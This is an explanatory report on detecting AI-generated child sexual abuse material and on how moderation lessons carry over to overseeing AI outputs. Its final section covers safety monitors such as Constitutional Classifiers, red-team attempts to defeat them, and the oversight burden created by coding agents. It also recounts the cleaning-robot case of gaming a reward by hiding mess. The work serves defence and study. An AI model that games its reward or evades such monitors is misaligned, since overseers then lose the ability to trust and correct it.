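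The Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the new power to test models but wants testing before release to be compulsory, not just permitted. The case for this is strongest for downloadable models, because a developer can fix a hosted generator after a bad result but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Testing a model without making an image

In July 2026, a WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced a test that avoids the legal problem by never producing an image. *Evaluation without Generation*, by Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, describes the method, called Gaussian probing.

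The image models they tested start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. An adaptor changes the calculations along the way, so the researchers look for its effects there:

1. They load the adaptor into the model and feed it random noise, with no prompt.
2. They record the values inside the model at chosen points during the steps.
3. They average these values over all the steps, repeat the process with more samples of noise, and average again.
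4. A simple classifier compares the resulting list of numbers with those of adaptors whose purpose is already known.

They never convert the result into a picture. Bodies with legal authority kept the CSAM adaptors, and the researchers never possessed them.

The method caught every CSAM adaptor for all three image models tested. But the samples contained only 18, 34 and 74 of them, so true recall could plausibly be as low as about 85%, 92% and 96%. The press release's "100 percent" also leaves out false positives. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless adaptors for two of the models and 4.2% for the third. For that third model, the researchers used only four noise samples instead of 512, partly for security reasons, and this may have made the results less reliable.

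At these rates, the method has the same problem as image classifiers. Suppose a host receives 100,000 adaptors a month, 100 of them made for CSAM (invented figures), and the method catches all 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 others, so its precision would be about 9%. With a rate of 4.2%, precision would be about 2%.

Adaptors are also harder for people to review than images. A US reviewer can't run the adaptor to check it, because that could produce CSAM. The host could look at the description, the sample pictures and the uploader's history, or hold the file back and refer it to the police. Delaying a harmless adaptor does little harm to its maker, so the method is already accurate enough to decide which files to hold back, but not to show that someone committed a crime.

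The paper tests whether someone trained an adaptor directly on CSAM, which is narrower than the press release's description of a test of whether a model can produce such material. A model may acquire that ability in other ways. Suriyakumar and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works on complete models, and they caution against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice.

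A second method, in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), examines only the numbers in the adaptor file. It extracts the main direction in which the adaptor changes each layer of the model, and uses these directions to infer what the adaptor was trained on. The method doesn't require running the model, so it could give a host with many uploads a first check that takes little compute.

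### What the EU ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned certain systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, prohibits a provider from putting such a system on the market in two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to produce CSAM.
2. CSAM is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

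The second case matters most for mainstream companies, because it effectively requires them by law to clean data and check prompts and outputs. A provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, so regulators will have to decide whether, for example, one failure in 200 difficult prompts is acceptable.

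To demonstrate this, a provider has to test. The ban allows authorised testing, but only where national law provides a defence. Elsewhere, a provider would have to rely on harmless substitutes or on methods such as Gaussian probing.

INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international association of hotlines, stresses that the ban still allows developers to build models capable of making such images, provided they add adequate safeguards before release. Users are not liable for accidental output. A parallel ban covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent.

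The rules are hardest to apply to downloadable models. If someone has to modify a model significantly before it can produce CSAM, the second case doesn't cover the original developer. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether adding a ready-made adaptor counts as significant. Anyone who publishes a model retrained for CSAM falls under the first case, but they may be anonymous or outside the EU.

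The ban also does little about individual offenders at home. It applies to "deployers" who use a system to make CSAM, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so criminal law has to deal with these offenders. In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to update that law to cover AI systems designed for CSAM, but the agreement still needs formal adoption. INHOPE points out that the ban doesn't remove images already in circulation either.

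### What a mark on an image proves

The AI Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. This duty began on 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. ChatGPT Images 2.5 marks its images with C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark.

C2PA is an open standard for a signed record attached to an image file. The record can show which program made the image, when, and what edits followed. It also contains a cryptographic hash of the image data, and the company that makes the program signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check that the signature is genuine and that the image still matches the record. If someone edits the image, the match fails unless the editing program adds its own signed entry.

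The weakness of C2PA is that the record is stored alongside the picture in the file. Platforms often compress or convert uploads into a new file, which loses the record unless the platform deliberately preserves it.

A watermark such as Google DeepMind's SynthID is part of the picture itself. The generator makes tiny changes across the image that people can't see but the right software can detect. As a simplified example, suppose the watermark consists of 100 hidden marks, each a 0 or a 1. An unmarked picture would match about 50 of them by chance. If the software requires at least 80 matches, it will mistake about one in 1.8 billion unmarked pictures for a watermarked one. If compression damages 10 of the marks, the other 90 still match, so the software finds the watermark.

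Watermarks therefore survive ordinary re-uploading much better than metadata, although heavier changes can destroy them. They also carry less information, and a platform needs the right detector for each kind of watermark. Using both watermarks and metadata makes sense, and OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

A valid mark is good evidence that a particular tool produced or edited the file. It doesn't prove that the picture is wholly synthetic, because editing a photograph of a real child with an AI tool can leave the same mark. Kale and colleagues call for marks that show which part of a picture a generator changed. Such marks would help investigators work out whether a child is real, but would not show whether the picture is illegal.

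A missing mark is weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images on a service are synthetic and half of these still carry a readable mark. Of the 950 unmarked images, 50 are synthetic, so a missing mark lowers the chance that an image is synthetic from 10% to about 5%. If only 5 of the 100 synthetic images carried a mark, the chance would fall only to about 9.5%.

The second calculation is probably more accurate for CSAM. Companies that mark their images generally also try to block illegal ones, while someone running a downloaded model may be able to turn marking off. Marks are therefore probably rarest on the images investigators most need to identify. They are more useful for resolving doubts about lawful images from companies that follow the rules.

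### Detecting AI origin from the picture alone

When an image has no mark, a platform can use a classifier that looks for traces of a generator, such as unusual textures or patterns too faint for people to notice. OpenAI's signal for AI-generated CSAM is one example. Like CSAM classifiers, these detectors can do worse on images from a new generator, which may leave different traces. Compression can also erase some traces.

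A detector's accuracy can also depend on what the picture shows. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that detectors trained only on harmless images did worse on explicit ones, while those trained on more varied images did better. Most detectors are trained on images generated from the same collection of everyday captions. A detector that scores very well on landscapes and pets might therefore do badly on CSAM, and developers can rarely get the illegal images they would need to test this.

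Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would be a poor filter for illegal ones. In the earlier worked example, a platform received 100 million images a day, of which 1,000 were illegal. Suppose 10 million of the images are synthetic, including 100 of the illegal ones. The detector would flag all 10 million, but only one in 100,000 of those would be illegal. It would also miss the 900 illegal photographs.

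#### Why a perfect generator would leave nothing to detect

There is also a theoretical limit on detecting AI origin. Any detector divides all possible pictures into two groups, those it calls synthetic and those it doesn't. Its recall is the share of generated images in the first group, and its false-positive rate is the share of photographs in that group. Let D be the largest difference between these two shares that any division could produce. Then for every detector:

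recall − false-positive rate ≤ D

If a generator produced each kind of picture exactly as often as cameras do, D would be 0, and a detector's recall would equal its false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing. If D were 0.1, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of photographs could catch at most 11% of generated images, however much training data or computing power it had.

The argument implies that generated images become harder to tell from photographs as generators improve, but it doesn't rule out detection today, because real generators aren't perfect. A watermark avoids this limit by adding a difference that people can't see. Investigators can also use evidence outside the picture, such as the device it came from or the generator that made it, if they find it.

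CSAM classifiers detect illegal images by what they show, so they could keep working even if a perfect generator made origin detectors useless. Classification might even become easier, because generated images would resemble the photographs in the classifiers' training data.

### Signing photographs instead

If generated images become too hard to recognise, the alternative is to certify real ones. A camera can sign each photograph when it is taken, using the same C2PA standard, and editing programs can add signed records of later changes. A newspaper or court could then check where a picture came from without having to recognise images from every new generator.

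A signature proves only that a particular device recorded the picture. A camera pointed at a screen can produce a validly signed photograph of a synthetic image, and someone who steals a signing key can sign anything. Signatures can also reveal who took a picture, which could endanger a journalist's source or a witness to abuse. Like other metadata, signatures can disappear when someone uploads the file.

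For CSAM, the largest problem is that abusers have no reason to certify their photographs. Most existing photographs also have no signature, including almost every older image of abuse. A valid signature on an abuse image would give investigators strong reason to look for a real child. But if they treated unsigned images as probably synthetic, they would neglect nearly all the children they are trying to find.

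## A combined system and how to measure what it misses

A hash match, a classifier score and a provenance mark are each one piece of evidence about an image. A platform can combine them by starting with the check that is most reliable and needs the least computation, then asking people to judge any images that remain in doubt. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends similar layers, including matching, classifiers, user reports, human review and regular measurement. A full design also needs rules for which evidence justifies which action, and a way to send corrections back to the earlier stages.

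### Seven stages

| Stage | Takes in | Passes on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hash matching | Every upload | Matches to a reviewer, the rest to the classifier | A loose threshold or a wrong list entry flags lawful pictures |
| 2. Classifier | Images that match nothing | Images above a low threshold, with their scores | It misses illegal images and flags lawful ones |
| 3. Other evidence | Flagged images, user reports, account history | A ranked queue | Malicious reports or a hijacked account put an innocent user near the top |
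| 4. Provisional action | The estimated chance that an image is illegal | A temporary block, or no action yet | The estimate comes from a service with a different mix of images |
| 5. Human judgement | The picture and its context | "Illegal", "lawful" or "unsure" | Two reviewers make the same mistake |
| 6. Ban and report | Images that people have confirmed | A report with the file and the evidence | The account's owner did not post the image |
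| 7. Corrections | Confirmed images and successful appeals | New hashes and corrected labels | A wrong confirmation reaches other platforms |

A user's report should put an image in the queue even if the classifier gave it a low score, because reports are one of the few ways to catch images the classifier missed. A clean account history is much weaker evidence, since every new account has one.

Companies can also exchange evidence about accounts. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme for sharing signals about child exploitation across platforms. A shared signal can help find an offender who uses several services, but if the first company was wrong, the others may suspect the same innocent person.

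Actions that a platform can undo need less evidence than a ban. When someone uses ChatGPT to look for abusive material, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A similar scale would work for uploads. The platform would first hold the one image, and would ban the user only after a person had judged that image.

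Reviewers need the "unsure" option for cases such as a picture of someone who could be 17 or 20. A more experienced colleague can then look at the picture, so that a guess doesn't end up on a hash list.

### The worked example with all the stages

The classifier in the worked example flags 900 of the day's 1,000 new illegal images and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 100,000 lawful ones. Suppose the later stages work as follows (all figures invented):

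- Ranking by other evidence sends reviewers 85% of the flagged illegal images and 10% of the flagged lawful ones.
- A first reviewer spends 30 seconds on each image, confirms 95% of the illegal ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the lawful ones.
- A second reviewer spends two minutes on each confirmed image, agrees on 98% of the illegal ones and repeats 20% of the first reviewer's mistakes.

| | Report every flag | Review every flag once | All stages | All stages, better classifier |
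|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Flags that people review | 0 | 100,900 | 10,765 | 1,900 |
| Reviewer hours | 0 | 841 | 117 | 45 |
| Lawful images reported | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Illegal images reported | 900 | 855 | 712 | 838 |
| Illegal images not reported | 100 | 145 | 288 | 162 |

In the last column there are so few flags that the platform skips the ranking and reviews them all.

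Compared with a single review of every flag, the full set of stages cuts reviewer hours by 86% and wrongful reports by 98%. It also loses 143 illegal images, mostly because they ranked too low for anyone to review. The better classifier recovers most of these and needs even fewer reviewer hours, so good stages are only a partial substitute for a good classifier.

The chance that an image is illegal rises from 0.9% after the classifier flags it to 7% after ranking, 88% after one reviewer confirms it and 97% after a second does. Under the invented ratios used earlier to weigh wrongful actions against missed ones, a block requires a 10% chance, a ban 80% and a report without review 95%. A typical ranked flag therefore falls just short of a block, while one confirmation is enough for a ban and two exceed even the threshold for a report without review.

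The second review has to be quick, because the first confirmation may already trigger a US company's duty to report. If a child seems to be in immediate danger, one confirmation should be enough.

These hours cover only the classifier's flags. If the platform also receives 9,000 copies of listed images a day, checking each match for ten seconds before any ban or report would add 25 hours of review a day.

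### How one wrong confirmation spreads

Confirmed images go on a hash list, so a reviewer's mistake can affect people who had nothing to do with the original case. With 20 wrongful confirmations a day, the platform would add about 7,300 wrong entries a year. Most would be private pictures that nobody uploads again. But if one were a popular joke image, and 50 platforms using the list each received 200 copies, that one mistake would cause 10,000 wrong matches.

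The other platforms would also trust the entry more than they should. It began as an uncertain judgement about a new image, but they would receive it as known material, which the EU's July law lets them report without human confirmation.

A platform should therefore add the hashes of images it confirms to its own list first, and a hotline's analysts should judge each image independently before sharing its hash. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, notes that companies use both their own lists and those of several nonprofits, and that matching is only as good as those lists. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company may add newly identified CSAM to an internal store of hashes, and it contributes hashes to NCMEC.

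Outsiders can check a hash list too. Concentrix, a company that supplies content moderators, agreed in 2023 to audit 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's list. It did the work for free, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, which calls the audit the first of its kind for any CSAM hash list.

#### Learning from appeals

Appeals can reveal that an image was wrongly added to a matching list, but only if someone counts them by image. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a case in which Meta had wrongly listed a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta's software then removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Meta restored their posts one by one but left the cartoon on the list until the case reached the Board.

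A rule to re-examine any entry whose first three appeals all succeed would probably have caught this early. If 5% of appeals succeed when an image belongs on the list, the chance that the first three all succeed is one in 8,000.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, describes a similar "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses matching for a group of images after a few successful appeals. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt the feature. Reviewers can also put a cleared image on an "ignore" list, which prevents future false matches. For CSAM, a complete pause could let illegal copies through, so it would be safer to keep blocking the image but stop all bans and reports until a person has looked at it again.

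A successful appeal should also correct the label used to train the classifier. But someone who has recovered a private family photograph may not want the platform to keep it for training. The platform could ask permission, or keep only the features the classifier computed from the photograph, although these may be of little use once the network changes.

Corrections from reviews and appeals mostly concern images that the classifier flagged, so someone has to look for the missed ones separately.

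### Finding what nobody flagged

In the worked example, the classifier misses 100 illegal images among nearly 100 million unflagged ones. A random sample of a million would contain about one of them, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Reviewing the sample would take about 8,300 hours.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, aim to estimate the share of missed items to within 20%, with 95% confidence. By the standard formula, a random sample has to contain about 96 missed items to be that precise:

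sample size ≈ 96 ÷ share of unflagged items that are illegal

A test of the approach used 1.7 million online comments. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those that a simple keyword filter let through, so a random sample of about 2,300 would be enough to measure that share. In the worked example the share is one in a million, so the sample would need 96 million images, almost the whole day's uploads.

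#### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more missed images by looking among those that scored just below the classifier's threshold for flagging. They divide the unflagged images into bands by score, sample each band separately, and weight the results by band size. Wei and colleagues found that this could halve the number of comments people had to label. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which classifies paragraphs of text, reduced the spread of its recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 by sampling according to score.

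The method works less well when illegal items are extremely rare. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed images are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged images, and the other 40 are among the remaining 99.8 million. Reviewers check 20,000 from each group:

- In the high-scoring group they find about 12 illegal images. Each represents five, which correctly gives 60.
- In the low-scoring group they almost always find none. The platform then estimates its recall at 94%, when it is really 90%.
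- About once in 125 audits they find one in the low-scoring group. It represents almost 5,000 images, and the estimate drops to 15%.

The estimate is right on average, but any single audit can be badly wrong. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, cites the extremely large weights on low-scoring images as a drawback and omits them. This produces a useful set of difficult test images, but without weights the results don't estimate recall on real uploads.

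Sampling by score therefore measures near misses well, but it reveals very little about illegal images that the classifier scores as clearly harmless, which may include many from a new generator.

#### Planted test items

Another approach is to test the classifier on illegal images that people have already identified. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF run these tests on a closed server and give developers only the results, broken down by type of content and group of children. If a classifier flagged 900 of 1,000 test images, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. For a group with only 100 images, it would be about 6 percentage points.

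A platform can run a similar test with new entries on a hash list, without planting anything. If a hotline lists 200 images that users had already uploaded to the platform, and the classifier flagged 150 of them at upload, its recall on those images was 75%. To calculate this, the platform has to keep the hashes and scores of unflagged images for a while, which some users will reasonably dislike.

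Both tests cover only images that somebody has found, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. The classifier may also have seen some of them in training.

Supervisors can also plant test items in the review queue to measure how often reviewers are wrong. The best test items are lawful pictures that people tend to misjudge, because adding illegal ones would expose reviewers to more images of abuse.

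#### A second classifier

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a second catch carry the mark. A second classifier allows a similar calculation:

recall of the first classifier ≈ illegal images both found ÷ illegal images the second found

If the second classifier finds 800 illegal images and the first also found 720 of them, the first classifier's recall is about 90%. Reviewers have to check the second classifier's flags as well, which could double their work.

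The formula assumes that the two classifiers make mistakes independently. If both were trained on the same hotline's images, they will probably miss many of the same pictures. With an overlap of 780 instead of 720, the formula would give 97.5%, even if the first classifier had still found only 900 of 1,000.

Two detectors check each other better when they are built in different ways. For example, François and colleagues note that a classifier trained on confirmed CSAM makes different mistakes from a nudity detector combined with an age estimator. User reports can also serve as the second detector, but they are unlikely to cover images in private storage.

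All three methods usually overestimate recall because they mostly find the easier misses. A platform should publish each estimate with its method and treat it as a probable upper limit.

### What companies should publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall. Their keyword filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. In the worked example, software that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of images correctly.

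Five figures would be much more useful:

| What to publish | Why it matters | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each action | Shows how sure a company is before it blocks, bans or reports | Amazon explained its loose threshold to a journalist only after sending 380,000 reports |
| Precision on real uploads | Shows how many flagged images are lawful | Google and Yubo gave the EU the share of flags that were wrong, but Google's figure covered only matching |
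| Recall by group of children and type of image | Shows whom the system protects least | OpenAI publishes test results by group, while Thorn and Google have no public model card |
| Appeals and reversals | Helps to reveal wrongful decisions | Meta gave the EU its totals |
| Share of reported files that a person viewed | Shows how much human judgement lies behind the reports, and affects whether US police need a warrant | Google publishes the share that software detected, which is a different figure |

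A company could publish the probability at which it takes each action and give the raw score threshold only to auditors. François and colleagues argue that secrecy is a poor main defence because offenders find weaknesses anyway. They prefer several layers of protection, so that one known weakness does not defeat the whole system.

Many existing reports mainly give counts. Wei and colleagues point out that a rise in removals can mean more harmful content, more moderation or a change in the rules. In 2023 they knew of only three companies (Facebook, YouTube and Snap) that published estimates of how common harmful content was on their services.

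A reporting template that the European Union (2024) adopted for the scanning law is more specific. For known CSAM, companies report how many complaints users made about removals and how many items the company restored. The reasons for complaints and the time taken to decide them are optional, although both would help to show whether the appeals process works.

Matching lists need error rates too. In a comment on the Colombian cartoon, CDT (2022), a US digital rights group, noted that Meta had published little about the list involved and that it was unclear whether it included hashes shared by other companies. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish how often lawful content wrongly ends up on each type of list. Meta declined, saying the figures could confuse people because a later check may correct an early mistake. That is a reason to publish the error rate both before and after the later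 checks, which can also fail, as the cartoon shows.

### Objections

#### Small platforms can't afford it

Many of the tools are free. OpenAI's guide points small companies to the IWF's matching service and to a Tech Coalition programme that gives them access to PhotoDNA, and it tells developers not to wait until every tool is in place. Finding reviewers and measuring recall are harder than getting the tools.

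At the prevalence in the worked example, a forum that receives 100,000 images a day gets one new illegal image a day. Its classifier would miss about 36 a year among more than 36 million images, and no affordable audit would find them. A small service should measure its own precision and rely on a hotline's tests to measure recall. Those tests might also encourage more services to use classifiers, since François and colleagues say organisations routinely give up on child safety tools they cannot evaluate.

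Small services could share a pool of trained reviewers to get a second opinion before banning or reporting a user, but people outside the service would then see its users' pictures.

#### Measuring misses invades privacy

In the example of sampling by score, reviewers open 40,000 pictures to find about 12 illegal ones, so they view more than 3,300 lawful pictures for each illegal one. This is hard to justify for private messages or storage. Platforms should limit such audits to public posts, and use closed test servers and newly listed images to check how the classifier performs on private pictures.

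Users also lose some privacy when the platform uses account history to rank images. The platform could limit this loss by checking the history only after the classifier flags an image, and by leaving the contents of other messages out of the ranking.

#### Encrypted services can't use it

With end-to-end encryption, the company's servers can't decrypt the picture, so they can't usefully hash or score it. The company can still act on reports from recipients, who can send it the decrypted picture, and can check profile pictures if those aren't encrypted.

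The company could also run the checks on users' phones before encryption, but Ofcom's new rules leave this out and the German Bar Association opposes it. If people reviewed the flagged pictures, the phones would have to send private pictures to the company. Software that only warned the user or blurred the picture, and reported nothing, would avoid this.

A company should also disclose how much material it cannot check. In the worked example, all the stages together report 71% of new illegal images. If half of all new illegal images were sent in encrypted messages that the company couldn't check, the share reported would fall to about 36%.

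#### Detection should stay limited to known material

In the worked example, matching alone would find none of the 1,000 new illegal images. Adding the other stages finds 712 of them, but it also produces 20 wrongful reports a day and means opening about 14 lawful pictures for each illegal image reported. Fourteen exceeds the cap of ten suggested earlier for private pictures, so for private messages, supporters of limiting detection to known images would have the better argument.

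With the better classifier, reviewers open only slightly more than one lawful picture for each illegal one they report, which makes the argument for looking for new material much stronger. A platform could start by running all the stages on public posts, where reviewers see only what users have shared openly, and use matching alone on private messages. It should extend the classifier to private messages only where the law allows it, and only after tests on the service itself show that reviewers would open fewer lawful pictures than the cap.

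## What this implies for overseeing new AI outputs

Like image generators, other AI systems produce things nobody has seen before. Language models write new text and computer code, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, take new actions such as editing files. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. There may be too many outputs for people to check, or the outputs may be too hard for people to judge. The lessons of image moderation apply mainly to the first difficulty.

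### Too many to check, or too hard to judge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains scalable oversight with a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its developers would train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours. The user is able to judge the room but doesn't have time to do so for every training example, so the developers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained this way could score well by hiding the mess under a rug.

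*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Giving the supervisor more time may not help, because someone with no training in mathematics could study a faulty proof for a week without finding the mistake.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes the cost of frequent human evaluation from the complexity of what AI systems do. AI already writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on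 how people can oversee so much output, but online platforms have been dealing with a version of this problem for years.

### Tests built from past failures

AI companies can test a new model on requests that made earlier models misbehave, just as software developers often write an automated test for each bug they fix so that they notice if it returns. Like a hash list, these tests take little effort to run and reuse judgements that people have already made. But a model that misbehaves in a new way can pass all of them.

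A trained monitor, meaning a classifier for text, code or actions, can catch failures that differ from past ones. But like an image classifier, it may be wrong about most of what it flags, because dangerous outputs are rare. Labels can also be uncertain, because a vaccine developer and someone planning a biological attack might ask the same question about a virus, and the text alone may not show who is asking.

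### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, one of the best-documented monitors of this kind, are meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The developers wrote rules for what to allow and what to block, and a language model generated training examples of both. Developers of CSAM classifiers can't lawfully generate training examples of the material they need to block.

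The classifiers also worked on requests they had not seen in training. With them, a Claude model refused more than 95% of new attempts to get forbidden information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. But the classifiers increased refusals of real users' queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor that works in stages:

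1. A linear probe checks every conversation. It computes a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already produced while working on its reply, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the sum is above a threshold, a separate classifier examines the request and the reply together.
3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all queries. Out of a million queries, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Most of the probe's flags can therefore be wrong without causing many refusals, because over 99% of the queries it flags still get an answer. People doing those 55,000 checks at 30 seconds each would need about 458 hours.

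A short formula explains most of the saving:

cost per query = a + e × b

Here a is the compute used by the first check, b is the compute used by the second, and e is the share of queries that need both. In an earlier two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of queries, so the average per query was about 0.43b. With a probe that uses almost no compute and an e of 5.5%, the average is about 0.055b, roughly an eighth as much. The table compares all four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

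| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

Anthropic says that the final system adds about 1% more computation and that wrongful refusals fell by 87% from the original 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of queries when Cunningham and colleagues tested it again, so most of that drop did not come from the new design. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it, and its main advantage is that it needs far less computation.

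Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the share of harmless queries refused, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused. The two figures are almost the same if dangerous queries are rare. If one query in 100,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), a million queries would include ten dangerous ones and lead to 500 refusals, so at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

The second classifier only checks what the probe flags, so the whole system's recall can't be higher than the probe's, however good the second classifier is.

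### Four lessons from moderation

#### Human judgement is the scarce resource

In the worked example, the weaker image classifier required about 112 human reviews for each illegal image found. Coding agents can create a similar burden. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

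Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The software site Hyrax reports a more revealing test, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, while an automated classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how often the classifier would interrupt harmless work.

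Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may pay more attention when the agent asks less often and about something larger, but they may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

The lessons from checking images are less useful for large pieces of work. A reviewer can judge most pictures in seconds, but understanding a major change to a program can take hours, and the next change will be different. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select some of this work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, development of that part stops until they can. A few audits could reveal that a team no longer understands its own code, but they would probably miss a single dangerous change, just as a random sample of uploads usually misses a rare illegal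 image.

#### Thresholds should follow the consequence

A platform needs less evidence to queue an image for review than to ban its owner. Anthropic used similar reasoning for its Claude Fable 5 model. When the biology classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected to the weaker model. It accepted many false positives because helping someone misuse biology could be catastrophic. Under the earlier rule for weighing errors, if a miss were 9,999 times as bad as an unnecessary switch, the system should switch whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.01%.

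In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85%. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests but did not publish how many it missed before and after. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

The cost rule is harder to apply here than to images because nobody knows how bad a catastrophe that has never happened would be, or how much one answer would contribute to it. Agents add a timing problem. A platform can usually hold a picture for a day without much harm, but an agent may take hundreds of steps that each look harmless. The user may be unable to undo the result, so a monitor has to judge the sequence before it is complete.

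#### Misses need their own measurement

Neither flagged images nor refusals show what a monitor misses, so Anthropic had people try to defeat the Constitutional Classifiers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Testers of the older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts.

This looks like a large improvement, but the evidence is thin. At the older rate, testers would have found three or four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The test also doesn't measure recall on real traffic, because people paid to defeat a system don't behave like a random sample of its users.

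Companies can also learn from defects they discover later. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to record how long each defect went unnoticed and what human and automated review it had received. This resembles checking how a classifier had scored images that a hotline later added to its list. But hotline staff look for illegal images independently of any one platform. There may be nobody doing the same for subtle errors in a program or proof, so the estimated miss rate could be far too low.

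#### People need a way to correct mistakes

The San Francisco father who lost his Google account had no effective way to explain why he had photographed his son. A chatbot user whose harmless request triggers a classifier usually has less at stake. According to Anthropic's support pages, users who turn off automatic switching between models can edit a flagged message and try again, or send it to a less capable model. But if the biology classifier stops a request before Claude replies, the user still pays for that request.

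Retrying helps one user with one message, but it doesn't correct the classifier. A scientist whose work regularly triggers it needs a more lasting solution, and Anthropic plans to give such researchers access through a separate programme. Like the nurse's message in the father's case, this supplies facts that the classifier can't get from the request.

An AI output may harm people who didn't use the AI. Suppose an agent writes a program that wrongly rejects applications for housing benefit. The applicants may not know that AI was involved, and the office may be unaware of the error. The applicants need a right to challenge the rejection itself, and someone has to notice if many successful challenges point to the same fault.

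### When reviewers can't see the mistake

Moderation systems depend on people being able to correct the software. A trained reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image, but someone reviewing a long proof or program may have all the information needed to find an error and still miss it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used an AI coding agent to complete six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

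The reviewers readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore have caught few of these mistakes.

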